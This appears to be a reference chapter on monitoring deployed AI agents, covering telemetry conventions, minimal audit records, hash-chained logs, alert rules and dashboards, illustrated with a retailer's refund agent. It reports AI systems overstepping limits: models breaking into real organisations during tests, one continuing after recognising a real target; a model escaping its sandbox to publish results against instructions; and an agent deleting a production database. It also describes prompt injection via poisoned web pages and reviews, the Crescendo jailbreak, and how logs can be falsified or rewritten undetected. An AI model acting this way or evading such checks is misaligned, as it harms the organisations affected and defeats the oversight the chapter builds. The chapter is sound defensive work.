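# Observability for deployed AI systems: security logs, live dashboards and anomaly detection

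## What can be recorded and watched in a deployed AI system

Observability is how well people can tell what a system did and why from the signals it emits while it runs. Much of the equipment that engineers use to monitor ordinary software also works for AI systems, but a deployed AI model is harder to follow for two reasons. First, the same request can produce different output on different runs. Second, an agent (an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a database, over many steps) chooses each step as it goes, so nobody can list its possible paths in advance. The deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) has to decide how much of this behaviour to record and how closely to watch it. The options range from a cheap protected log that staff open only after something has gone wrong to more expensive software that scores every session (one continuous run of work,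 from first request to last action), raises alarms and can stop the model.

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself, and it comes in three forms. A log is a time-stamped record of individual events, such as a login, a prompt or a tool call. A metric is a number measured over time, such as requests per minute. A trace is a linked record of every step in serving one request or session, and each timed step is called a span.

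### One request, from login to reply

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent on its website, using a model that it rents from another company, the provider. A customer logs in and types that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her money back. The retailer's application searches its document store and retrieves the refund policy. It then calls the model, sending it the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message and the text of the policy. The model responds with a request that the application run a tool called `issue_refund`, with an order number and an amount. The application runs the tool against the payment system and sends the result to the model in a second call. The model then produces the reply that the customer reads.

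| Step | Log | Metric | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Account, time, success or failure | Failed logins an hour | Usually nothing: the trace starts when the agent does |
| Prompt | Time, session, and the text if the retailer keeps it | Requests a minute | The agent's own span opens |
| Retrieved documents | Which store, which documents | Documents per request | A retrieval span |
| First model call | Model, time, outcome | Duration, amount of text processed | A model-call span |
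| Tool call | Tool, order number, amount | Refunds an hour | A tool span |
| Second model call | Model, time, outcome | Duration, amount of text processed | A second model-call span |
| Reply | Time, and the text if the retailer keeps it | Time from prompt to reply | The agent's span closes |

A log shows whether a particular customer received a refund at two o'clock. A metric shows whether refunds have doubled since lunch, and it is small and quick to read because it contains no data on individual customers. Only a trace links a refund to the policy document that preceded it and the model call in between.

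### How OpenTelemetry names the steps

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for telemetry, so that one company's monitoring tool can read data from another company's software. Its "semantic conventions" are agreed names for the things that telemetry describes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one kind of span for each kind of step. A model call becomes a span whose name starts with an operation, such as `chat`, and ends with the model's name. The span must include the operation and the provider, and should include the number of input and output tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and the reason the model stopped. A search of the document store becomes a `retrieval` span with an identifier for the store. A tool call becomes an `execute_tool` span with the tool's name.

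OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walk-through on the project's blog, shows how the pieces fit together in a coding assistant. One `invoke_agent` span sits at the top, with a `chat` span below it for every model call and an `execute_tool` span for every tool call. The assistant also emits two metrics, the duration of model calls and the number of tokens they used. For the broken kettle the tree would look something like this, with invented names and timings:

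```
invoke_agent customer-service     6.1 s
  retrieval refund-policies       0.3 s
  chat (first model call)         2.4 s
  execute_tool issue_refund       0.9 s
  chat (second model call)        2.2 s
```

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves instructions, prompts and replies out of the tree because it treats them as sensitive and often bulky. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional, as are the search query and the list of retrieved documents. With the default settings, the retailer's trace therefore shows that the agent called `issue_refund` and that the call took 0.9 seconds without an error, but not the order or the amount. This is enough to find a slow component, but it is little help in a security investigation, because an attack on a language model usually consists of text.

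A deployer that wants the text can put it on the spans themselves, or put it in a separate store and leave a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers the first option best suited to situations such as testing before release. It recommends the second for live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, since the separate store can have its own access controls. Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, any function that uploads content should run whether or not the span is in the sample, so a deployer can keep every conversation even if it discards most of the timings.

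Some gaps remain even then. A retrieval record needs to hold only an identifier and a relevance score for each document, so if someone cleans up a document after an incident, the identifier leads to the edited version. The fields for a model call include a conversation identifier, but the software fills it in only when one is readily available, and developers who manage their own chat history have to add it themselves. None of the fields listed for a model call identifies the customer, so the retailer also has to link the conversation to the customer's login.

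The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they have the status "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice that replaced an old page, confirms the move. The field names given here predate the move and may change again. Greptime (2026), another vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. The project tells the makers of older software to keep emitting the old names unless a user asks for the new ones. Two applications in the same company can therefore use different names for the same fact, and a search or alert rule written for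 one will find nothing in the other. Even so, three widely used coding assistants, VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can all export telemetry through OpenTelemetry.

Traces also tend to break where one agent hands work to another. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe a system at IBM in which five agents record their model calls and tool calls. When an answer is wrong, the team can use these traces to find whether the fault lay in the choice of agent, a tool call or a model call. But each agent writes its own log, so following one request across several agents means joining the logs afterwards. They propose passing the trace's identifying details along with the work. OpenTelemetry supports this, but somebody has to build it.

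### How a manipulated model can look healthy

Operations teams have traditionally watched uptime (whether the service is running), latency (how long it takes to respond) and the error rate. These signals suit software whose programmers specified every step in advance, because such software usually fails by stopping, slowing down or reporting an error.

A post on Microsoft's security blog describes an attack that ordinary health metrics would miss. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and passes the text back. The email agent treats the text as trusted input, follows the instructions and forwards confidential documents to unauthorized recipients. This technique is usually called prompt injection. Uptime, latency and error rate all look normal because the page loaded, the model responded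 and the email went out. None of these metrics measures whether the text came from a trusted source.

Microsoft recommends recording the context, meaning everything the application assembled for the model to act on. For each run, the deployer should record which pieces went into the context, where each came from and what level of trust the system assigned it, along with tool arguments and the permissions in force. Microsoft also recommends using one stable identifier throughout a conversation, because some attacks spread over many turns. In Crescendo, a known technique for talking a model out of its restrictions, each message looks harmless, but the conversation gradually escalates until the model produces the forbidden output. A system that examines requests one at a time is unlikely to detect this. Finally, Microsoft recommends that deployers record baselines of normal behaviour, such as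 the usual frequency of tool calls, and send alerts when behaviour departs from them.

Microsoft sells observability products, and the email story is a constructed scenario with no figures on how often such attacks happen or how often better telemetry catches them. The reasoning holds without those figures, though, and Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion for a different purpose in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how agents fail and how operators can maintain them. They argue that conventional anomaly detection on logs can find odd patterns but is inadequate for failures peculiar to agents, such as a faulty plan for dividing up a task. They also point out that an agent can finish a task without succeeding at it, as when a coding agent completes a build with no sign of trouble but leaves the software full of bugs. Finally, they note that hostile input can push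 an agent into unauthorised actions even when the agent itself has not malfunctioned.

Microsoft recommends using OpenTelemetry's conventions and capturing the full context, but the conventions omit that context by default. In the email scenario, a deployer that only switches on the standard instrumentation would get a trace of successful model calls and a successful call to the email tool, without the hidden instructions or the recipients' addresses. Capturing everything would make it possible to reconstruct the theft, but a person or an automated system would still have to notice it.

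### NIST's survey of the field

There is no accepted method yet for monitoring deployed AI systems. The most thorough survey of the question is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. Drawing on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) conclude that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are "nascent". In *New Report*, the accompanying announcement, NIST describes AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space".

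Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with its own question:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant laws and directives?
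- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

This section is mainly about security monitoring, but it also covers functionality where the same signals serve both purposes, as they often do. If an agent suddenly starts calling a tool twice as often as usual, the cause may be an attacker or a recent model update, and the metric is the same in either case. The cause can be just as hard to identify with drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or outputs after deployment.

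Participants interviewed by Rao and colleagues said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for when a deviation should trigger a review. They also had trouble collecting logs from infrastructure spread over many machines, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly had been found. The only barrier the survey lists as specific to security is detecting deceptive behaviour, since a model might act differently when it is observed.

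This evidence is about what practitioners find difficult, and it includes no measurements of how well any method works. The organisers worked from notes rather than recordings of the workshops, and two reviewers sorted the statements into themes. The separate attendance counts of 33, 26 and 157 add up to 216, but the stated total is over 250. The literature review stopped at papers from June 2025, so it misses more than a year of work on agents. The tools have probably improved since then, but OpenTelemetry's conventions were still unfinished in August 2026, which suggests that agreement on common methods has been slower.

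### Who holds which data

Part of the difficulty is that no single party has the whole record. Rao and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Srikumar and co-authors, which says that developers, hosts and providers each "have only partial information". The kettle refund shows how the record is divided.

The provider receives whatever the retailer sends to the model: the standing instructions, the customer's message, the policy and, on the second call, the tool's result. Because the provider serves many companies, it can notice someone trying the same trick on fifty of them. It does not have the login, and its only evidence that a refund took place is a line of text in the second call.

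The retailer, as deployer, has the login, the document store, the payment record and the reply. It can see only its own customers' activity and cannot inspect the model's internal workings. It may not be sure which model answered, because many hosts offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider's name in a span is the software's best guess and may be wrong.

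The user sees the conversation on her screen and knows what she meant. She also knows what happened afterwards, such as whether a payment reached her bank, so she is often the first person to notice that the agent acted wrongly. She is a poor judge of why it did so, because she normally can't see the instructions and documents behind its reply.

Who can record what depends on how the system is deployed. A deployer that runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has released it for anyone to download) on its own machines also has the records a provider would otherwise hold, and the model's developer sees nothing. When employees use AI services through personal accounts, their employer has no record of that use, a problem that participants raised in NIST's workshops.

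A model's developer learns how its customers' users behave only if the deployer monitors them and passes the information on. Rao and colleagues cite two legal obstacles to sharing it. Activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to share their data. In practice, only the deployer can link a person, a prompt and a payment from its own records, so what it chooses to keep largely determines what anyone can find out later.

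### Four levels of investment

The four levels below are this reference's own ranking of the deployer's options, in rising order of investment; no standards body ranks them. To see how they differ, suppose an attacker has posted a product review containing hidden instructions. The review was added to the retailer's document store, and the agent now sends some refunds to the attacker's card.

1. Protected security logs. The retailer records security-relevant events, such as logins and tool calls, in a place where neither the agent nor an intruder can alter them. Staff read the log after customers complain, and find out which refunds went astray and when.
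2. Full traces that staff can search. The retailer keeps every step of every session, with the content. Staff can now look up all the sessions that retrieved the poisoned review and read what the model did next in each. They are still looking backwards.
3. Live dashboards with fixed alert rules. Screens show the metrics as they change, and software sends an alert (a message to a person or a program) when a condition that somebody wrote in advance comes true. A rule against refunds to a card other than the one that paid would catch this attack at the first attempt, provided somebody had thought of it.
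4. Anomaly detection with staff or software ready to respond. A detector compares behaviour with a baseline and flags departures for which nobody wrote a rule, such as an unusual sequence of retrievals and refunds. Someone is on duty to investigate, or a program has the authority to pause the session. The responder is part of the level, because an alert that nobody acts on leaves the retailer where it was at level 2.

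A higher level does not always include the ones below it. Many companies already own a SIEM (security information and event management), software that gathers logs from many systems, searches them and raises alerts. They can use it to run fixed rules over plain logs, combining levels 1 and 3, without storing full traces. A company that does this will get its alert about the refund quickly, but without a trace it will have trouble finding the review that caused the refund.

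## The case for good logs first

The main reason to spend first on complete, protected logs is that a deployer can install a better detector later but can't go back and record past sessions. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, argues in *System Observability* that a firm can analyse a security problem fully only if it began collecting data before the problem appeared. It recommends that every application that uses a model log at least the users' inputs, the model's outputs, calls to other software and any information that crosses a trust boundary (the line between a system the firm trusts and one it doesn't). It also considers blocked prompts useful, since a run of failed attempts may reveal an organised campaign.

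The case for good logs is stronger because intrusions can go undiscovered for months. In August 2024, Australia's national cyber security centre and agencies from eight other countries issued *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which covers computer networks in general. It warns that an incident can take up to 18 months to discover, and that some malware sits on a network for 70 to 200 days before doing visible harm. Default retention periods are often too short, and many systems overwrite old logs when their storage fills up. A retailer that keeps 30 days of logs and discovers a break-in after six months will have no record of how the intruder got in.

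The clearest demonstration with AI models came in July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic wanted to know whether its Claude models had ever done something similar. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July staff began reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything.

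Anthropic had no reason to write an alert for this in April because it believed the test machines had no internet access. It could still check for it three months later because it had stored the transcripts. The model's written reasoning, also in the transcripts, showed that in one incident it had recognised its target as real and carried on. A deployer that learns of a new kind of attack is in the same position, although these incidents happened in tests rather than in a service with customers.

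Logs also have to come before the more expensive levels because an anomaly detector needs a baseline, which a deployer can derive only from records of normal activity. Logging also requires fewer people, since staff can read logs later, while an alert at three in the morning is useful only if someone is awake to act on it. An engineer still has to make sure that log collection hasn't stopped.

None of these organisations argues that logs alone are enough. ASD's ACSC treats a detection strategy as one of four key parts of good logging. FINOS puts anomaly detection first among its reasons to log, and Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring would have helped it find its incidents sooner. Their advice supports setting up logs first, then adding detection and monitoring.

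### What a minimal record contains

No standards body has settled what an AI agent's log must contain. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several drafts in progress, and one of its working groups has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). According to a related IETF draft (2026), its minimum record includes the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorization decision, the time and an identifier for matching records across systems. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that the current version requires the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A refund log built to that minimum could show that the agent had permission to issue a refund without showing which card received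 the money.

The list below fills that gap and adds version numbers, filter verdicts and configuration changes.

| Field | What the retailer records | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Universal time, to the millisecond | Put events from several systems in order |
| User and agent | Customer account; agent name and version | Link an action to a person and a piece of software |
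| Session number | The same number on every step | Collect everything from one conversation |
| Model and prompt version | Exact model; version of the standing instructions | See whether behaviour changed after an update |
| Input and output | The text, or a hash and a pointer to the text | Find hidden instructions |
| Tool and arguments | Tool name, order, amount, destination card | Establish what the agent did |
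| Permission used | The grant, its limits and who approved it | Tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones |
| Result | Success, failure or refusal | Tell attempts from completed actions |
| Filter verdict | Which filter ran and what it decided | Find attacks that the filter missed |
| Configuration changes | A separate record for each change to prompts, tools, permissions or filters | Find the change that let an attacker in |

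A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. If the data changes, so does the fingerprint.

Suppose the poisoned product review described earlier leads the agent to send a $250 refund to the attacker's card. The record of that tool call might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```
{
  "record": 2,
  "time": "2026-09-14T14:02:07.412Z",
  "user": "customer-48213",
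  "agent": "customer-service/3.2.0",
  "session": "s-90417",
  "model": "example-model-2026-08",
  "prompt_version": "refunds-v14",
  "input":  {"hash": "5be1...09", "text_at": "store/s-90417/in-4"},
  "output": {"hash": "d2f8...71", "text_at": "store/s-90417/out-4"},
  "documents": ["refund-policy v3", "review-5512 v1"],
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order": "A-10277", "amount": "250.00", "card": "...7731"},
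  "permission": {"grant": "g-118", "limit": "300.00", "approved_by": "refunds-manager"},
  "result": "success",
  "filter": {"name": "injection-check v5", "verdict": "pass"},
  "configuration": "c-206",
  "previous_hash": "c07a...4e",
  "hash": "81b3...d5"
}
```

An investigator can see that the agent had permission to make the refund, that the filter found nothing wrong, and that the agent had read review 5512. Looking up the order in the payment system would show that the customer had paid with a different card. If the retailer keeps old versions of reviews, the investigator can use the version number to find the text the agent read.

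*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual vendor's proposal to the IETF, bars raw inputs and outputs from the log and requires hashes instead, including for tool arguments. A hash can confirm that a text someone produces later is the original. But nobody can search a hash for hidden instructions or run a new detector over it, so Anthropic couldn't have made its July discovery from hashes alone. Like OpenTelemetry, the proposal lets a deployer keep the text in a separate store, as the record above does. Hashing also protects short, predictable values poorly, because anyone who knows the format can, for example, hash every amount from $1 to $1,000 and see which one matches.

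The permission field also needs care. In a case Zhao invented for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the authorization server, the separate system that issues permissions, has no matching grant. The confirmation shows only that the interface registered a click under somebody's account. For the retailer, the grant should specify what the approver agreed to, and the system that issued it should keep its own copy.

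### Keeping intruders away from the log

Some attackers edit or delete the logs on the machines they break into, so the retailer should send each record to a central store as soon as the agent's software produces it. ASD's ACSC recommends putting that store on a separate or segmented network and letting only staff with a justified need change or delete records. In a cloud service, a separate account provides much of this protection. The agent's software gets permission only to add records to that account, so an intruder who steals the agent's credentials can't use them to erase earlier records.

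Read access to logs needs limits too. Volt Typhoon, a group that has attacked critical infrastructure since mid-2021, searched Windows logs for successful logins to help identify user accounts. An AI agent's log may be even more useful to an intruder because it can contain customers' messages and the exact wording that got past a filter.

Write-once storage adds protection against the retailer's own administrators. Cloud providers offer storage in which no one can alter or delete a file until a date the customer sets. Someone with a stolen administrator password can still add false records, but can't remove the true ones before that date.

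Clocks need protection because investigators rely on them to put events in order. In Zhao's example, the authorization server logs a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock were five seconds slow, the logs would show delivery before approval. ASD's ACSC recommends that all systems use one trustworthy time source and record universal time in a single format. In case an agent controls its own clock, Sharif also suggests comparing its timestamps with those of the outside tools it calls.

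### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

A hash chain links each record to the one before it, so that a change to an old record shows up later. The idea is older than language models. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for AI agents, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. The rule is

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

where H is the hash function, || means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h_i is the hash stored with record i. Real systems generally use a function such as SHA-256, whose output is 64 hexadecimal characters.

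A much weaker function makes the arithmetic easy to check. Let H be the remainder after dividing by 997, the starting value be 500, and each record be a refund amount written with three digits. The agent makes refunds of $40, $250 and $60.

| Record | Amount | Previous hash joined to amount | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 040 | 500040 | 543 |
| 2 | 250 | 543250 | 882 |
| 3 | 060 | 882060 | 712 |

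An intruder now changes the second refund from 250 to 025 to hide its size. A program that checks the chain joins 543 to 025, divides 543025 by 997 and gets a remainder of 657. The stored hash is 882, so the program reports a break at record 2.

The intruder could replace 882 with 657. The program then accepts record 2, but at record 3 it joins 657 to 060 and gets 037, which doesn't match the stored hash of 712. If the intruder changes 712 to 037 as well, the whole chain passes the check. Only someone who kept a copy of 712 where the intruder couldn't reach it can then detect the fraud.

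With SHA-256, there is no known practical way to find another record that produces the same hash, which is easy with remainders. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can still recompute every hash in it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, therefore lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it outside, for example in write-once storage. If the retailer does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite only the records added since the last copy without being detected. The outside copy also reveals when someone has deleted records from the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

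A retailer worried only about intruders can keep that copy in a second account of its own. One that expects a dispute with a customer or a regulator should give it to another organisation because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log that the operator controls still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

A chain also complicates deletion, because removing a customer's message changes the record that contains it and breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by chaining fingerprints of the content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the message and the chain remains valid.

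### Events that never reached the log

Even a valid chain with its latest hash stored elsewhere protects only the records it contains. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

The software that calls tools on a model's behalf, known as a harness, usually also writes the record of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a coding agent's harness writes false records. They added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made aider omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

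They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason, or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across five harnesses, only 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. But the records looked complete and orderly, so a reader could not tell which ones were misleading.

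The remedy is a second record that the agent's software doesn't write. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the harness and the model from outside that software, then compared the two records in both directions. In their cleanest test, with every rule fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were short coding jobs of seven minutes at most, and the researchers made the alterations themselves, so the rates may not hold for other agents.

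A retailer already has a second record of the events that matter most, because the payment system keeps its own list of refunds. If that list shows 412 refunds by the agent on Monday and the agent's log shows 411, the log is missing one. The comparison is less reliable if a person can use the agent's account. In Zhao's email example, the mail gateway lists four emails and the agent's log lists three, but a person may have sent the fourth from the same account. Giving the agent an account that no person uses removes the ambiguity.

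### Application logs and AgentTrace

An ordinary application log might contain a single line for the $250 refund:

```
14:02:07 POST /refunds 200 0.9s
```

The line shows a successful request but doesn't link it to a conversation, a document or a permission. An IETF draft on audit architecture (2026) describes the same problem in existing audit mechanisms, which often capture isolated events without consistently recording what the user wanted, who delegated the task or how permissions changed.

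Structured agent logging writes every step in fixed fields with shared identifiers. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that does this for three kinds of activity, which they call surfaces:

- Operational: the agent's method calls, with their timing and results.
- Cognitive: prompts, model outputs and any reasoning that the model writes out.
- Contextual: the agent's dealings with outside systems, such as web services, databases and files.

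When the agent starts, AgentTrace replaces each of its public methods with a wrapper. The wrapper records a start event, runs the original method and then records either a completion or an error. If the model's output contains a marked section of reasoning, the wrapper removes it from the answer and logs it separately. AgentTrace records calls to outside systems using OpenTelemetry's tools, which modify common software libraries to report their activity. Every record has a trace number, so an investigator could follow the fraudulent refund from the model's reasoning to the method call and then to the request that reached the payment system.

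AlSayyad and colleagues propose a design but report no experiment. They describe the overhead as minimal but give no measurement of it, and they don't test whether the logs help anyone detect an attack or whether the logs would survive one. A trial on a working agent would be needed to show whether the design works.

Some of AgentTrace's choices suit debugging better than security. The operational records summarize a method's arguments, so the amount and the card may be missing. The wrappers run inside the same program as the agent, where an intruder who controls the program could probably disable them. The local files are append-only, but the design includes no hash chain. AgentTrace also never lets a logging failure stop the agent, so a refund can go through with no record of it. For systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, Sharif instead requires a record of the authorization before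 any money moves. A retailer that follows Sharif will have a more complete log, but its refunds will stop whenever logging fails.

The logged reasoning can help explain why an agent did something, but it is the agent's own account. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to investigate agent runs from the records and to label which pieces of evidence they cited rested on more than the agent's own words. All three overestimated the share that did, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The tool arguments and the payment record are safer places to start an investigation.

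### Making sure somebody reads the logs

The main objection to spending on logs first is that nobody reads them. Anthropic's case supports both this objection and the argument for logs. Evidence of the April break-ins sat in its files until late July, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and the partner running the tests could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Without the intrusion at Hugging Face, the evidence might have sat there much longer.

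Regular review doesn't require a team on duty, however. A scheduled program can run a few fixed searches every night and send the results to whoever handles security in the morning. For the refund agent, these would look for:

- refunds in the payment system with no matching log record, and log records with no matching refund;
- refunds to a card other than the one that paid;
- configuration changes that nobody approved;
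- tool calls made after a filter had raised a warning in the same session;
- stretches with no records, or timestamps that run backwards;
- a chain whose hashes don't match the copies kept outside.

Each of these is a short query over fields already in the minimal record or the payment system. Most of the work is following up the matches, so a search that returns fifty legitimate refunds every morning needs narrowing before people start to ignore it.

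Staff should also read about twenty whole sessions a week, which takes an hour at three minutes each. This shows them how the agent normally behaves and gives them ideas for new searches. It will rarely catch an uncommon attack. If one session in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of twenty has about a 2% chance of including one. The retailer also shouldn't rely on readers to spot tampering. In Dai and colleagues' study, a panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records as altered, but also 10% of the unaltered ones.

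When staff learn of a new attack, they can search the whole log for earlier cases and add that search to the nightly list. The retailer might do this after reading about poisoned reviews at another shop, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

ASD's ACSC tells organisations to write down how they will monitor their logs but doesn't say how often to review them, so the deployer has to decide. With nightly searches, an attacker could obtain fraudulent refunds for almost a full day before anyone sees the first one. The retailer could instead run the card search every minute and send any match to someone's phone, but that would be a level 3 live alert rule and would need someone available to respond.

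## The case for watching in real time

With a nightly search, the retailer can learn of a fraudulent refund up to a day after the money has gone. Advocates of live monitoring argue that this is often too late for an AI agent, which can do serious and sometimes permanent damage in seconds. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, misread a routine task and deleted the company's production database and backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

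But a live alert would also have come too late. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, did all the damage. Nobody can read an alert and act on it in nine seconds. PocketOS needed either a check before the call ran or a way to reverse it. Railway did recover the data, apparently in full, and now keeps anything deleted through its API for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

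Slower failures make a better argument for watching in real time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one. OpenAI had assigned a model to a public contest in training small language models efficiently and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to confine it), then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other contestants had already seen the method and used it. Someone watching live would have had most of an hour to step in.

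*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites a case at Meta in which an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The damage grows the longer such an exposure lasts, so an alert is useful even if it arrives after it has begun.

### Who argues for it

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* makes the fullest case for watching in real time. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, published it in September 2025 with contributors from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities and research institutes. The non-profit reasons that an agent's actions cause harm directly, so the critical time to intervene is the moment of action. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages. The retailer's agent does at least two of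 these all day. Partnership on AI also concedes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly tuned system may overwhelm its operators.

Srikumar and Nguyen also report that agents are doing more, with the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or move money rising from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends live monitoring because nobody can test every outcome before an agent goes into service.

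Limiting what agents can do leaves less to watch. Where a limit or an undo button is available, as it was at Railway, it is usually the better first step. But Srikumar and Nguyen argue that limits cover only the failures somebody predicted. Fixed alert rules share this weakness to a lesser degree, because a rule can describe a bad result without describing its cause. A rule against refunds to the wrong card would catch one caused by a poisoned review, a stolen password or an ordinary bug.

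### From event to response

A live pipeline carries the same records as a good log, but it processes them as they arrive.

1. Stream. The agent's software sends each event to a central collector within seconds. An event that the software never produces can't trigger anything, and Partnership on AI found in another report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, that today's agent frameworks don't consistently generate the records that companies need.
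2. Group. The collector joins events that share a session number. Ten refused tool calls in ten sessions may come from ten confused customers, while ten in one session look like someone testing the locks. The retailer should group by destination card too, because the poisoned review causes only one bad refund per session. The pattern appears when five sessions pay the same card.
3. Count. Software totals the events over a time window, such as refused calls in the last five minutes.
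4. Display. A dashboard shows the totals and how they have changed.
5. Test. Software compares each event or total with the alert rules.
6. Route. A match goes to a person, or to a program that can stop the agent.

A rule that counts events in fixed windows can miss a burst that a sliding window would catch. Suppose a rule fires at five refused calls in five minutes, and a session produces three at 14:04 and three at 14:06. Fixed windows from 14:00 to 14:05 and from 14:05 to 14:10 contain three calls each, so the rule doesn't fire. A sliding window covers the five minutes up to each new event, so its count reaches five at 14:06 and the rule fires.

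The retailer's first rules might look like this, though the thresholds are invented. IMDA lists repeated failed tool calls and attempts at unauthorised access as examples of events that deserve an alert.

| Condition | Window | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to a card other than the one that paid | Single request | Hold the refund |
| Five refused tool calls in one session | 5 minutes | Notify staff |
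| Refunds above $1,000 in one session | 1 hour | Stop the session |
| Email to an address outside the customer's account | Single request | Hold the email |
| No events from the agent while the website is busy | 2 minutes | Notify staff |

The two rules that hold an action have to run inside the application, after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. They can't run on the stream, because a streamed event usually describes something that has already happened. The last rule monitors the pipeline, because a broken collector would otherwise look the same as a period with little activity.

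### What belongs on the dashboard

Since the usual health metrics can look normal during an attack, an AI dashboard also needs panels about what the agent is doing:

| Panel | What it shows | What a change might mean for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by type | Calls to each tool per minute | Refunds rise while order lookups don't, so the agent may be paying without checking |
| Denied permissions | Refused requests, by tool and session | Someone is probing for what the agent can reach |
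| Filter hits | Inputs and outputs that a safety filter flagged | A campaign of attacks has begun, or a filter update has gone wrong |
| Token spending | Text processed, by agent and session | The agent is stuck in a loop, or someone is using it for their own work |
| New destinations | Cards, email addresses and websites the agent has never used before | Money or data is going somewhere unfamiliar |

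Tracking token spending catches a common fault. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells a system for controlling agents, said in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop, using up tokens, than carrying out a grand attack.

A dashboard reveals problems only when someone is looking at it, and even an attentive viewer will miss small attacks, because one fraudulent refund among 400 makes no visible difference to a line on a chart. When an alert wakes someone at three in the morning, though, the dashboard lets them see within a minute whether the problem affects one session or all of them and when it started. The stored history also helps staff set alert thresholds. If legitimate sessions regularly produce four refused calls, a rule that fires at three will raise frequent false alarms. A retailer with little money should therefore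 pay for alert rules and someone to respond to the alerts before it pays for a wall of screens.

### Notify, hold or stop

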